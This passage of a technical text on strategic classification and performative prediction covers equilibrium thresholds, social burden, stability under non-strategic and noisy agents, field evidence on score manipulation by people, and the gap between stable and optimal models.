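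Here everyone faces the same costs, and at a threshold of 0.75, everyone with an original score above 0.5 gets in, so the bank would not want to accept anyone below the threshold. In the earlier example with whole-number scores, by contrast, five good applicants could not raise their scores and stayed below the threshold.

There are so many equilibria because no applicant scores in a range just below the threshold. When the threshold is 0.7, for example, nobody scores between 0.45 and 0.7, so the bank can't use the data to choose among thresholds in that range. The choice matters a great deal to the applicants, since a lower threshold would save them money.

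How the bank breaks such ties also affects retraining. Suppose it can change the threshold in steps of 0.001 and keeps the current one if no other is strictly better. If the threshold starts at 0.5, each refit raises it by one step to exclude the crowd that has just arrived, and the process stops at 0.625 after 125 rounds. If it starts at 0.9, the first refit lowers it to 0.5, and the same climb follows. But if the software breaks ties by placing the threshold in the middle of an empty range, the threshold will move from 0.625 back to about 0.5 and start climbing again.

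### Local equilibria

A bank that only tries small changes can get stuck at thresholds above 0.75. At 0.9, a slightly lower threshold changes no decisions, and a slightly higher one rejects a large group of mostly qualified applicants. The bank would have to drop below 0.65 to accept the qualified applicants it is rejecting. The same reasoning applies up to θ = 1, so the locally stable thresholds are those from 0.625 to 1.

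This agrees with a general result of Jagadeesan and colleagues for thresholds on a continuous score, where higher scores make a positive label more likely and every agent best-responds. The locally stable thresholds then form an interval, from the threshold at which exactly half of the agents who move have positive labels up to the highest threshold available.

Jagadeesan and colleagues add in a footnote that, if all agents best-respond, any pure-strategy local Nash equilibrium is locally stable. In such an equilibrium, the agents' features are best responses to θ, so the decision-maker faces D(θ), provided that ties between best responses don't change the distribution. No nearby model has a lower loss on these data, so θ is a local minimum of DPR(θ, φ) in φ and hence locally stable.

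The converse can fail, because the definition of local stability also includes stationary points that are not minima. In the pursuit game, every model is a stationary point but, as we saw earlier, a local maximum on its own data. Any small move away lowers the decision-maker's loss, so no model is a local Nash equilibrium. In the earlier example with loss (θ² − 1)² − zθ, the stationary points θ = ±0.5 at κ = 3 are also local maxima on their own data.

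In the threshold example, the two notions coincide. The error jumps at θ because many people are clustered there, so it has no slope at that point, and a locally stable threshold has to be a local minimum.

### What each equilibrium costs the applicants

The stable thresholds in the example differ little in accuracy, but considerably in what they ask of applicants. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this by the social burden, which is the average cost that people with a positive label would have to pay to be accepted:

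Burden(θ) = E[lowest cost of reaching an accepted x′ from x | y = 1].

In the example, qualified applicants have scores with density 2x, and reaching θ from a lower score x costs 4(θ − x). The burden is therefore the integral of 8x(θ − x) from 0 to θ, which is 4θ³/3.

| Threshold | Error rate | Social burden | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.3125 | 0.167 | best if nobody could move; not stable |
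| **0.625** | 0.2656 | 0.326 | lowest stable threshold |
| **0.75** | 0.25 | 0.5625 | highest stable threshold; Stackelberg |
| **1** | 0.3125 | 1.333 | only locally stable |

Going from 0.625 to 0.75 lowers the error rate by less than two percentage points but raises the burden by 73%. The burden can exceed 1, the value of acceptance, because it includes costs that people would refuse to incur. Milli and colleagues prefer the burden to the average utility of qualified people, which is the value of the decision they get minus the cost they incur, because average utility is meaningful only if people respond optimally. Averaged over all qualified applicants, the cost actually incurred rises only from 0.115 to 0.146. Much of the additional burden falls on qualified people for whom the cost of acceptance now exceeds its value. The bank accepts 86% of qualified applicants at 0.625 and 75% at 0.75.

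Milli and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. They assume that the cost of changing one's features depends only on the probability of a positive label before and after the change. They also assume that raising this probability costs more the further one goes, and that lowering it costs nothing. People then move to the accepted features that cost least to reach, which are those with the lowest probability of a positive label. Any classifier therefore has the same accuracy and burden as some threshold on this probability, so it is enough to study thresholds.

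If the cost is also continuous and every probability from 0 to 1 occurs in the population, the Nash thresholds form an interval that ends at the Stackelberg threshold. The proof has three parts:

- The Stackelberg threshold is the highest one that a person with a probability of 0.5 can afford to reach. At this threshold, everyone the bank accepts has a probability of at least 0.5 and everyone it rejects has a lower one, so the bank has no reason to change it.
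- No equilibrium lies outside the range from 0.5 to the Stackelberg threshold. Below 0.5, the people who move up to the threshold are mostly negative. Above the Stackelberg threshold, the bank rejects some people with a probability above 0.5.
- If a threshold is an equilibrium, so is every higher one up to the Stackelberg threshold. Raising the threshold raises both ends of the range from which people move, so the crowd at the threshold becomes more qualified.

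Within this range, raising the threshold never reduces accuracy or the burden, and any gain in accuracy comes with a higher burden. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer Nash equilibria, since an institution can choose one of the lower thresholds and still be in equilibrium. For disaster aid, they recommend a threshold between the two extremes, because people in need may find it very hard to prove it and false claims use up scarce money.

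A weakness of the argument is that an institution that can select an equilibrium by announcing a threshold is already moving first, and if it cares only about accuracy, it will announce the Stackelberg threshold. The result is more useful to an institution that also cares about the burden. In the example, such a bank can adopt 0.625 and will have no reason to raise it when later data arrive. A threshold of 0.55 would not be stable, because retraining would raise it to 0.625.

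The burden can also differ between groups. Suppose that two groups have the same distribution of features among their positive members, but one group's cost for any change is k times the other's. Its burden is then also k times as high, so the gap between the groups is k − 1 times the other group's burden and grows with the threshold. If a small group in the example has k = 1.5, the gap is 0.16 at a threshold of 0.625 and 0.28 at 0.75.

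Differences in features can have a similar effect. In a sample of 301,536 credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. They assumed, without measuring it, that the cost of raising a score was proportional to the number of points gained. Under this assumption, the gap in burden between the two groups widened as the lending threshold rose.

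### When there is only one equilibrium

Multiple equilibria create a coordination problem. The table shows the bank's error rate in the threshold example if the bank uses one stable threshold while the applicants prepare for another.

| | Applicants prepare for 0.625 | Applicants prepare for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank uses 0.625** | 0.2656 | 0.25 |
| **Bank uses 0.75** | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

If the bank uses 0.75 and the applicants prepare for 0.625, the bank makes more mistakes than in either equilibrium, and everyone who raised their score has wasted the effort. Brückner and colleagues note that the losses from such a mismatch can be arbitrarily large in general. They therefore consider it rational to play a Nash equilibrium only if it is unique.

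In the spam game, the provider chooses the weights of a linear filter, and the senders choose altered versions of the training emails. The provider minimises its own loss plus a penalty on large weights, and the senders minimise theirs plus a penalty on large alterations. An equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and smooth, the penalties are smooth and strongly convex, and the sets of possible choices are convex, closed and bounded.

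Uniqueness requires more. As functions of the filter's score, the two sides' losses must have the same curvature for every email. There is also a technical condition, which holds if the penalty for altering one email does not depend on the alterations to the others. Finally, the penalties must be strong enough. If the provider's penalty has weight a and the senders' has weight b, the condition is

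a·b > τ² · Σ cᵢdᵢ / (λμ).

Here λ and μ are the smallest curvatures of the two penalty functions, and cᵢ and dᵢ are the weights that the provider and the senders give to email i. The constant τ is half the largest absolute value of the sum of the two losses' slopes. If the provider uses the logistic loss and the senders use its mirror image, the two losses have the same curvature and τ is at most 1/2.

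The penalties play a similar role to the constants in the performative strength ρ = εβ/γ. A stronger penalty on the filter's weights increases γ, and a stronger penalty on altering emails makes the data less sensitive to the filter, which reduces ε. But the condition also depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict. If one side's loss rises about as fast as the other's falls, the slopes nearly cancel and τ is small, so weak penalties are enough to satisfy the condition.

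A constructed game in which each side chooses one number shows why conflict helps make the equilibrium unique. The decision-maker chooses θ between −1 and 1 to minimise θ²/2 + 2θz, and a single agent chooses z between −2 and 2. If their interests conflict, the agent minimises z²/2 − 2θz and responds with z = 2θ. The decision-maker's best reply to z is −2z, or the nearest end of the range if −2z falls outside it, so the only equilibrium is at θ = 0. If their interests are aligned, the agent minimises z²/2 + 2θz and responds with z = −2θ. The decision-maker's best reply is the same as before, so there are three equilibria, at θ = −1, 0 and 1.

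The performative strength is 4 in both versions, so the convergence theorem for RRM does not apply to either. With aligned interests, RRM settles at −1 or 1. With conflicting interests, it alternates between −1 and 1 unless it starts at 0, so retraining can fail to converge even when the Nash equilibrium is unique.

Brückner and colleagues compute the equilibrium by methods other than retraining. One uses the Nikaido–Isoda function, a weighted sum of how much each player would reduce its cost by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The largest possible value of this sum is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so the algorithm searches for the point where this maximum is zero. This requires more information than retraining because the provider must know the senders' cost function as well as its own.

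Their uniqueness theorem replaces a 2009 theorem by Brückner and Scheffer whose proof contained an error. The error was to infer that the sum of two matrices had only eigenvalues with positive real parts because each matrix did. This inference fails for the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1). Both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 12 and −8.

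## Do stable classifiers still exist when some people do not respond strategically?

In the threshold example of the previous section, the thresholds from 0.625 to 0.75 were stable because nobody scored just below the threshold, so the bank had no reason to lower it. This gap exists only if everyone who would gain by raising their score to the threshold does so. Suppose that one applicant in ten never changes their score, perhaps because they have not heard of the threshold. Then no threshold is stable, because some of these applicants score just below it and most of those are qualified, so the bank can make fewer mistakes by accepting them.

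Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for a wide range of populations. They use it to argue against standard microfoundations, the assumption that every agent knows the classifier exactly and best-responds to it. (In macroeconomics, microfoundations are assumptions about individuals from which economists derive the behaviour of a whole economy.)

### Why agents move exactly to the threshold

The argument requires only that staying put has zero cost and that the cost of moving is continuous and grows with distance. Because moving has a cost, a best-responding agent moves only if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance. If the agent moved to a point strictly inside the accepted region, the straight line from their old features to their new ones would cross the decision boundary at an earlier point, where they would also be accepted at a lower cost. A best-responding agent therefore either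 stays put or moves exactly to the boundary.

If anyone moves, this leaves a crowd at the threshold and a gap below it, where everyone for whom acceptance was worth the cost of moving has left. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that two common relaxations keep the gap. Differences in agents' costs affect who moves but not where they move to. Agents who only approximately maximise their net benefit may overshoot the threshold, but they will not stop short of it, because they would bear the cost of moving without being accepted.

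Differences in cost can still rule out a performatively stable threshold, even when everyone best-responds. In a constructed example, half of the applicants pay 4 per unit of score, as before, and the other half pay 20, so the second group moves by at most 0.05. At least half of the crowd is qualified only if θ is 0.608 or more. But at those thresholds, some applicants in the second group have scores above 0.5 and are too far below the threshold to move, so the bank would do better to lower it to 0.5. No threshold is therefore performatively stable. Thresholds of 0.608 or more are still locally stable, because applicants just below them all move up. If costs had no upper limit, some people would stay put at every distance below the threshold, and local stability would disappear too.

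*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a similar problem without any threshold. In its simulation, a linear rule predicts an outcome from three behaviours. Everyone best-responds, but some people find it ten times as easy as others to change their behaviour. Retraining on the latest data alternated between rules that put high and low weight on the most predictive behaviour. Retraining on all past data approached an equilibrium, but only after more than a thousand rules.

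### A few people who never move

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no threshold classifier is even locally stable when a share p of the population, chosen at random, never moves and everyone else follows standard microfoundations. This holds for any p strictly between 0 and 1. The classifier accepts everyone with a score of at least θ, and the 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The result assumes that scores are continuous and that the probability of a positive label rises with the original score. This probability equals 1/2 at a score b, which lies strictly inside the range of available thresholds and would be the best threshold if nobody moved.

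Suppose first that θ is above b. All the strategic agents just below θ have moved up to it, so only people who never move remain there. Their scores are above b, so most of them have positive labels. If the bank lowers the threshold slightly, it accepts them and changes no other decision, which reduces the loss.

Now suppose that θ is at or below b. The crowd at θ came from lower scores, so most of its members have negative labels. Raising the threshold slightly rejects the whole crowd. It also rejects the people who originally scored between the old threshold and the new one, but their share goes to zero as the step shrinks, while the crowd stays the same size. A small enough step therefore reduces the loss. (At the lowest available threshold there may be no crowd, but raising the threshold still helps, because the people it rejects are mostly negative.)

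So no threshold is a local minimum or a stationary point of the loss on its own data. Where there is a crowd, the loss jumps and has no slope, and at the lowest threshold without a crowd, the slope is not zero.

Both steps of the proof require 0 < p < 1. If p = 0, lowering the threshold into the gap changes nothing, because the gap is empty. If p = 1, there is no crowd to reject, and b is stable.

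Continuous scores also matter, because they put some of the people who never move just below any given threshold. In the first bank example, five applicants could not raise their scores, yet a cutoff of 5 was stable. All five scored exactly 5, and nobody could score between 4 and 5.

### How retraining cycles

When the threshold is slightly above b, a bank that fully retrains has two options. It can step just above the crowd, or it can drop to b, which accepts the crowd but also accepts the qualified people who never moved. In the threshold example, where b = 0.5, the error rate after stepping up minus the error rate after dropping is

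p(θ − 0.5)² − (1 − p)(0.625 − θ)/2.

The first term is the number of additional errors on people who never move, and the second is the number of errors the bank avoids by rejecting the crowd. As long as the difference is negative, the bank raises its threshold one step at a time, as it did when everyone was strategic. The difference reaches zero at a threshold τ(p). Above τ(p), the bank lowers its threshold to 0.5 and the climb starts again. The table shows τ(p) and the length of the climb if the bank can change the threshold in steps of 0.001.

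| Share who never move | τ(p) | Upward steps before each drop |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.622 | 122 |
| **0.5** | 0.604 | 103 |
| **0.9** | 0.560 | 60 |

In general, τ(p) is close to the lowest locally stable threshold of the fully strategic population when p is small, and it falls towards b as p approaches 1.

Each time the bank drops its threshold, the change looks like an improvement on the data it has at that point. For p = 0.5, the bank's error rate is 26.6% when the threshold is at its peak, and a threshold of 0.5 would reduce it to 26.1% on the same data. But after the bank adopts 0.5 and the applicants respond, the error rate is 28.1%.

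Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated retraining on 100,000 people. The half with positive labels had scores drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1, and the half with negative labels had scores drawn from one with mean 0. Retraining converged when everyone responded strategically, but oscillated widely even when only about 1% did not.

However, the gain from changing the threshold can be very small. In the threshold example, τ(p) is the threshold closest to being stable, because the two options are equally attractive there. Leaving it would reduce the error rate by 0.15 percentage points for p = 0.1, and by less than 0.6 points for any p. So a bank that changes its threshold only for gains of at least 0.6 points could stay at τ(p) indefinitely.

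For p = 0.01, even the old stable threshold of 0.625 is within 0.016 percentage points of the best alternative. If such a bank had 10,000 applicants, only about a dozen would be people who never move and have scores between 0.5 and 0.625. Whether the bank changed its threshold from 0.625 would depend on how many of them repaid. The theorem rules out exact stability, but approximate stability is still possible with a small tolerance δ.

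### Why low sensitivity does not help

The earlier existence theorems relied on ε-sensitivity, which the map in the threshold example satisfies with ε = (1 − p)/2. If the threshold rises by a small amount h, a group making up (1 − p)/4 of the population moves up by h. A further share of (1 − p)h can no longer reach the threshold and stays about 0.25 below it. Each change adds (1 − p)h/4 to the earth mover's distance, for a total of (1 − p)h/2.

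For p = 0.9, ε is therefore only 0.05. With a strongly convex loss for which β = γ, the performative strength ρ would also be 0.05, and retraining would converge almost immediately. People who never move would help in that case, as we saw for populations that respond only in part, but under the 0-1 loss they destroy stability.

This case differs because the 0-1 loss is neither convex nor continuous. Moving the crowd by 0.001 changes the distribution very little in earth mover's distance, but if the crowd crosses the threshold, every member's decision changes. Jagadeesan and colleagues use the same kind of example, with uniform scores and a linear cost, to show that a Lipschitz distribution map (one that is ε-sensitive for some finite ε) does not guarantee a stable classifier.

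Standard microfoundations do not guarantee a finite ε either. Let scores be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the cost of moving from x to x′ be |x² − x′²|. At a threshold of 1, everyone can afford to move. At 1.01, the 14% with the lowest scores cannot, and they stay where they are instead of moving to the threshold. For small increases, the share that drops out grows with the square root of the increase, so no finite ε is large enough. (The paper restricts thresholds to at most 1, so the example needs a slightly wider range.)

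### Smoothness in the aggregate

The decision about a person changes abruptly when the threshold passes their score, but the average loss over a population can still change smoothly. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this aggregate smoothness. It requires that DPR(θ, φ) has a gradient with respect to φ, and that this gradient is continuous in both θ and φ. For thresholds, the gradient is the density at φ of people with positive labels minus the density of people with negative labels. The condition therefore holds if both densities exist and vary continuously with the score and the deployed threshold, but it fails if a nonzero fraction of the population has exactly the same score.

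If Θ is compact and convex, aggregate smoothness guarantees that a locally stable model exists. The proof applies Brouwer's theorem to a step of RGD, as does the existence proof by Anagnostides and colleagues. In their proof the step is continuous because the loss is smooth, whereas here continuity comes from the population's aggregate smoothness.

The paper's appendix has a plus sign before the gradient where the step needs a minus, and changing the sign repairs the proof. With a plus, a fixed point in the interior of Θ would still have a zero gradient, but a fixed point on the edge of Θ might not be stable, because the loss could fall toward the interior.

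This guarantee still holds when a fraction p of people do not respond strategically. The decoupled risk is then p times the ordinary risk on the original population plus (1 − p) times the decoupled risk for everyone else. If both terms have continuous gradients, so does their sum.

The theorem guarantees only that RGD has a fixed point. This point need not be part of a Nash equilibrium, as the earlier examples with non-convex losses showed.

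### Noisy response

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose the noisy response model to get a smooth population from individual behaviour. Each agent perceives the classifier θ as θ + ξ and best-responds to that, where ξ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The noise can represent a secret or hard-to-interpret rule, or agents' imperfect control over their own features. Two other 2021 papers, by Ghalme and colleagues and by Bechavod and colleagues, study agents who do not fully know the classifier, but Jagadeesan and colleagues expect imperfect responses even when the classifier is public.

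Adding the noise to the perceived threshold rather than to the agent's final features ensures that nobody spends more on moving than acceptance is worth. Among all models of behaviour that respect this limit and in which lowering the threshold never causes anyone to be rejected, standard microfoundations lead to the highest performatively optimal threshold, and therefore to the highest social burden. To reach that threshold, someone with a score of b would have to spend exactly what acceptance is worth. Anyone below b would have to spend more, so they don't move, and a higher threshold could only exclude people who are more likely positive than negative.

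In the threshold example with noise, two kinds of people score exactly θ: those who started there and those who moved there because they believed θ was the threshold. Positive and negative people are equally common in the first group when θ is 0.5, and in the second when θ is 0.625. If σ is well below 0.25, the locally stable threshold is a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.625, with weights of 1 + p and about 0.2(1 − p)/σ, respectively.

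| Share who never move | Noise σ | Locally stable threshold | Full retraining from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.05 | 0.600 | converges to 0.600 |
| **0.5** | 0.05 | 0.571 | 0.550, 0.567, 0.571 |
| **0.5** | 0.01 | 0.609 | 0.525, 0.545, 0.563, 0.578, 0.590, 0.599, back to 0.5 |
| **0.5** | 0 | none | climbs to about 0.604, then back to 0.5 |

With σ = 0.01, the threshold 0.609 locally minimizes the error rate on the data it produces, and small gradient steps converge to it. But a bank that considers all thresholds can cut its error rate by 0.3 percentage points by lowering the threshold to 0.5, so full retraining cycles much as it does without noise. A performatively stable threshold needs more noise than this. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' simulation, the noise that removed the large oscillations had a standard deviation of about 0.32, roughly a third of the distance between the two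 groups' average scores.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also bound how quickly the data can change with the classifier. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Under noisy response,

TV(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ‖θ − φ‖/(2σ).

If no two points in the feature space are more than R apart, the map is ε-sensitive with ε at most R/(2σ). This bound follows from the distance between two normal distributions with different means, because changing the classifier from θ to φ only shifts the distribution of what agents perceive. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that retraining converges for smooth, strongly convex losses, but this still requires ρ < 1. When β = γ, the bound guarantees this only if σ is more than half of R. The bound can be very loose. In the threshold example, ε is at most 0.5 at any noise level.

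With noise, the applicants are no longer in equilibrium even if the bank is. In the first row of the table, a quarter of all applicants move and half of those aim too low, so one applicant in eight raises their score but is still rejected. These applicants would have done better not to move. If people learn from such mistakes, σ will shrink over time, and retraining that used to converge may start to cycle.

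Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating σ in practice by asking people where they think the threshold is. But a survey would miss errors caused by a lack of control rather than a lack of knowledge. The paper's guarantee also requires an accurate estimate to be useful. If σ is 10% too high and there is a single feature, the bound guarantees only that the error rate of the classifier that looks optimal is at most 46 percentage points above the true optimum.

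### How people actually respond

Jagadeesan and colleagues support their case with data that show no crowd at the cutoff and no gap just below it. In 2003, many US lenders used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for their best rates, but the distribution of scores in a dataset from that year is smooth from 300 to 850. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers come, but a 2012 study found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding points.

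This is good evidence against standard microfoundations in those two settings, but only weak evidence for noisy response, because the data would look equally smooth if hardly anyone responded to the cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders also use other information and different cutoffs. More generally, they prove that any distribution map that keeps the share of positive labels constant can result from some pattern of individual behaviour, so we cannot infer how individuals respond from the overall distribution.

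People do crowd around a cutoff when someone knows it and controls the score. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied New York's high school exit exams, which teachers at the students' own schools once graded. Teachers raised scores that were just below important cutoffs, until reforms ended the practice. A raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that determined eligibility for social programmes. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

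The New York case also resembles the mixed population in which no threshold is stable. In a 2016 version of the study, Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs, so scores bunched just above each cutoff while many students remained below it. But teachers were more likely to help high-achieving students, and the theorem assumes that the people who never move are a random sample.

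Jagadeesan and colleagues' fourth source is a field experiment in Kenya, in which Björkegren and colleagues installed an app on the phones of 1,557 people. In some weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings for using their phones like a high-income earner. Only some participants saw the formula that determined their pay. The table shows how participants' weekly behaviour changed, with standard errors in brackets.

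| Behaviour | Pay per action (US cents) | Change with formula hidden | Change with formula shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outgoing calls** | 0.625 | −6.6 (9.9) | +11.8 (9.1) |
| **Outgoing texts** | −0.395 | +14.4 (16.4) | −15.7 (15.0) |
| **Incoming texts** | 0.065 | +12.0 (20.6) | −11.9 (18.8) |

Participants who saw the formula changed their outgoing calls and texts in the direction that increased their payment, while those who did not see it changed theirs in the opposite direction. None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

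Jagadeesan and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people both overshoot and undershoot the decision boundary. The experiment cannot show this because it had no boundary; pay rose in proportion to each behaviour. Under a linear rule with quadratic costs, even perfectly rational people would shift their behaviour smoothly. The standard errors also don't directly show how much individuals differed, because they measure uncertainty about the average change.

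Other parts of the experiment suggest that people respond strategically, but to very different degrees. When the app paid participants for each text, they sent about 25 more texts a week for every US cent offered per text. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

A model of best-responding agents also proved useful. Björkegren and colleagues estimated how hard each behaviour was to change and used the estimates to design rules that anticipate manipulation. When participants could see the rules, these robust rules had an average error of $4.31 across three prediction tasks, compared with $4.93 for standard rules. The model underestimated both errors, predicting $3.85 and $4.34 respectively. In a revised analysis, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock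 and Knight (2025) estimated that revealing the rule reduced performance by 23% for standard rules and 9.3% for robust ones. They knew of no other work that had tested such algorithms under real manipulation.

To test noisy response directly, researchers would need a hard cutoff that people know about, and each person's score before and after they learn of it. They could then measure how many people never move (p) and how widely the others miss the cutoff (σ). In the threshold example, p and σ determine whether full retraining settles down or cycles.

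## Is a stable classifier a good one for the decision-maker?

A bank that has reached a stable classifier can stop retraining, but another classifier might have a lower performative risk PR(θ). If the data react only weakly to the model, a stable classifier is close to optimal. If they react more strongly, a stable classifier can be the worst one available, even when retraining converges to it from every starting point.

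### The distance from stable to optimal

Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex and the distribution map is ε-sensitive. Suppose also that moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, the loss's Lipschitz constant in the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model θₛ and every optimal model θₒ then satisfy

‖θₛ − θₒ‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

To see why, write d for the distance between the two models. Since θₛ is the best model on its own data, strong convexity makes θₒ worse there by at least (γ/2)d²:

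DPR(θₛ, θₒ) ≥ PR(θₛ) + (γ/2)d².

The data that θₛ and θₒ induce are at most εd apart, so evaluating θₒ on the wrong one of the two changes its loss by at most Lεd:

DPR(θₛ, θₒ) ≤ PR(θₒ) + Lεd.

Together these give

PR(θₛ) − PR(θₒ) ≤ Lεd − (γ/2)d².

Because θₒ is optimal, the left-hand side cannot be negative, and the theorem follows. The same inequality limits the excess risk of a stable model to L²ε²/(2γ), since the right-hand side is never more than that. Halving the sensitivity therefore cuts this limit to a quarter. Perdomo and colleagues state a looser limit, which also depends on how fast the loss changes with the model. In the coin example, the theorem's limit on the distance is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083.

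If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, γ is zero and the bound is infinite. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² during retraining. If Θ has diameter 1 and ε is below 1, they can choose λ so that RRM converges to a model whose excess risk is at most of order √ε/(1 − ε). The bound above gives a better rate for small ε. The total excess is at most λ/2 + L²ε²/(2λ), where the first term comes from the penalty itself, so a penalty proportional to ε keeps the excess at most of order ε. RRM still converges if λ is greater than εβ.

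### When the stable model is the worst one

The bound is too loose to help if L is large compared with γ/ε. In a constructed example, let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be θ²/2 − θz, and let the data respond with z = 0.8θ. The best model for given data is z, so retraining replaces θ with 0.8θ and converges to 0, the only stable model. But the performative risk is

PR(θ) = θ²/2 − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ²,

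which is highest at 0. The table follows retraining from the optimal model 1.

| Model in use | Its loss | Refitted model | Refitted model's loss on the same data | Its loss once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −0.300 | 0.8 | −0.320 | −0.192 |
| **0.8** | −0.192 | 0.64 | −0.205 | −0.123 |
| **0.64** | −0.123 | 0.512 | −0.131 | −0.079 |

Each refit appears to offer a small improvement but makes the result worse by a larger amount. The theorem holds here, but with L = 1 it only guarantees that the optimum is within 1.6 of the stable model. Since every model is within 1 of the stable model, this bound doesn't exclude any of them.

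This is a special case of a construction in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021). In the general version, PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)‖θ‖², so the stable model 0 is the best one if ρ is below 1/2 and the worst if it is above 1/2. For ρ between 1/2 and 1, retraining reliably converges to the worst model, and we can make the excess risk as large as we like by enlarging Θ. The paper compares a stable classifier to someone in an echo chamber, whose ideas are approved of there but may not hold up elsewhere.

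The quality of the stable model can depend on a part of the loss that has no effect on retraining. Adding z²/2 to the loss in the example turns it into the squared loss ½(θ − z)². The new term does not depend on the model under evaluation, so every refit gives the same result as before. But the performative risk is now 0.02θ², so the stable model 0 is the best one.

This matters when the decision-maker cares about the data themselves. A lender might want accurate predictions and a low default rate, and could add a penalty for defaults to its loss. As Miller and colleagues point out, retraining would end at the same models with or without this penalty. To take the penalty into account, the lender has to anticipate how borrowers will respond.

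### Minimising performative risk directly

Miller and colleagues therefore propose minimising PR itself. Standard methods can do this reliably if PR is convex, but a convex loss does not guarantee that, as the example shows. With one parameter and enough smoothness, the second derivative of PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) is

∂₁₁DPR + 2∂₁₂DPR + ∂₂₂DPR.

Strong convexity makes the last term at least γ. Sensitivity and smoothness keep the mixed derivative between −εβ and εβ, so the middle term is at least −2εβ. Miller and colleagues introduce a condition called mixture dominance, which requires DPR(θ, φ) to be convex in the deployed model θ for every fixed model φ. Under this condition the first term is at least zero, so the sum is at least γ(1 − 2ρ) and PR is convex whenever ρ ≤ 1/2. This bound on ρ is half the threshold for the convergence of RRM, and the construction above shows that it is sharp.

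PR can be convex under much stronger responses if the data form a location-scale family, in which the model shifts and stretches a fixed distribution by amounts linear in θ. The loss must also be strongly convex in the data. In a constructed example, an outcome always has mean 10, but a forecast of θ gives it a standard deviation of θ/2. Under the squared loss ½(θ − z)², the only stable forecast is 10, with a risk of 12.5. The optimal forecast is 8, which is too low by 2 on average but reduces the standard deviation from 5 to 4 and the risk to 10.

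Even if PR is convex, the decision-maker cannot compute its gradient without knowing the distribution map. They can instead deploy slightly perturbed models and move towards those with lower risk. For a model with k parameters, getting within δ of the lowest risk this way takes on the order of k²/δ² samples.

Miller and colleagues offer a faster method for data of the form z = z₀ + Mθ, where M is an unknown matrix. The decision-maker first deploys many random models and estimates M by least squares, then deploys the model θ = 0 to collect samples of z₀. It can then simulate the response to any model and minimise the simulated risk without further deployments. If the data have about as many dimensions as the model, this takes on the order of k/δ samples. For k = 10 parameters and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 samples instead of a million.

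Miller and colleagues tested the method on the credit-scoring simulation, where applicants' features shift in exactly this way. The method was only slightly less accurate at ε = 100 than at ε = 0.0001, whereas greedy and lazy deploy hardly improved after 10,000 samples. It also clearly beat both of them at ε = 0.0001. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that stable models are significantly worse even when people barely respond.

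That conclusion seems doubtful. For the logistic loss, we can take L to be the length of the optimal parameter vector. If the quadratic penalty was as strong as in the original simulation (γ of about 0.054), the theorem implies that the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most 0.4% of that length. Greedy and lazy deploy had probably not converged.

### The case for stability

Minimising performative risk requires either many experiments on real people or a model of how they respond, which can be wrong. Retraining uses only data collected while the current classifier is in use.

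In the example with the loss θ²/2 − θz, suppose the response is 0.4θ but the decision-maker estimates it as 0.6θ. The estimated risk is −0.1θ², so the decision-maker deploys 1 or −1. The true risk is 0.1θ², so these are the two worst models. Retraining would have led to 0, which is optimal here.

An optimal model also often looks worse than a rival on the data its own deployment produces, as model 1 does in the table above, whereas a stable model never does. To keep the optimal model, the organisation must convince its staff, and perhaps a regulator, that the rival's advantage would disappear once the rival was deployed. The evidence for that comes from other deployments or from a model of how people respond to the classifier.

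A low performative risk benefits the decision-maker, sometimes at other people's expense. To minimize this risk in the forecasting example, the decision-maker deliberately predicts 8 for an outcome that averages 10. In the earlier lending example, the Stackelberg threshold imposed a higher social burden than any other stable threshold.

### Would a forecaster choose a stable prediction?

An organisation that wants stable predictions may have to pay someone else to make them, a problem that Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. As before, if the expert announces p, the true probabilities become f(p). The expert is paid according to a strictly proper scoring rule S. An expert who accounts for their influence on the probabilities chooses p to maximise S(p, f(p)), and the best choice is generally not a fixed point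 of f.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance if the expert announces 70%, and each additional percentage point announced raises that chance by a quarter of a point. Under the quadratic rule, the expert's score is twice the probability announced for the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all announced probabilities. Announcing 70% scores 0.58 on average. Announcing 80% raises the true probability to only 72.5% but scores 0.59, the highest average possible. Correct forecasts of near-certain events score higher than correct forecasts of uncertain ones, so the expert accepts some error to make the event more certain.

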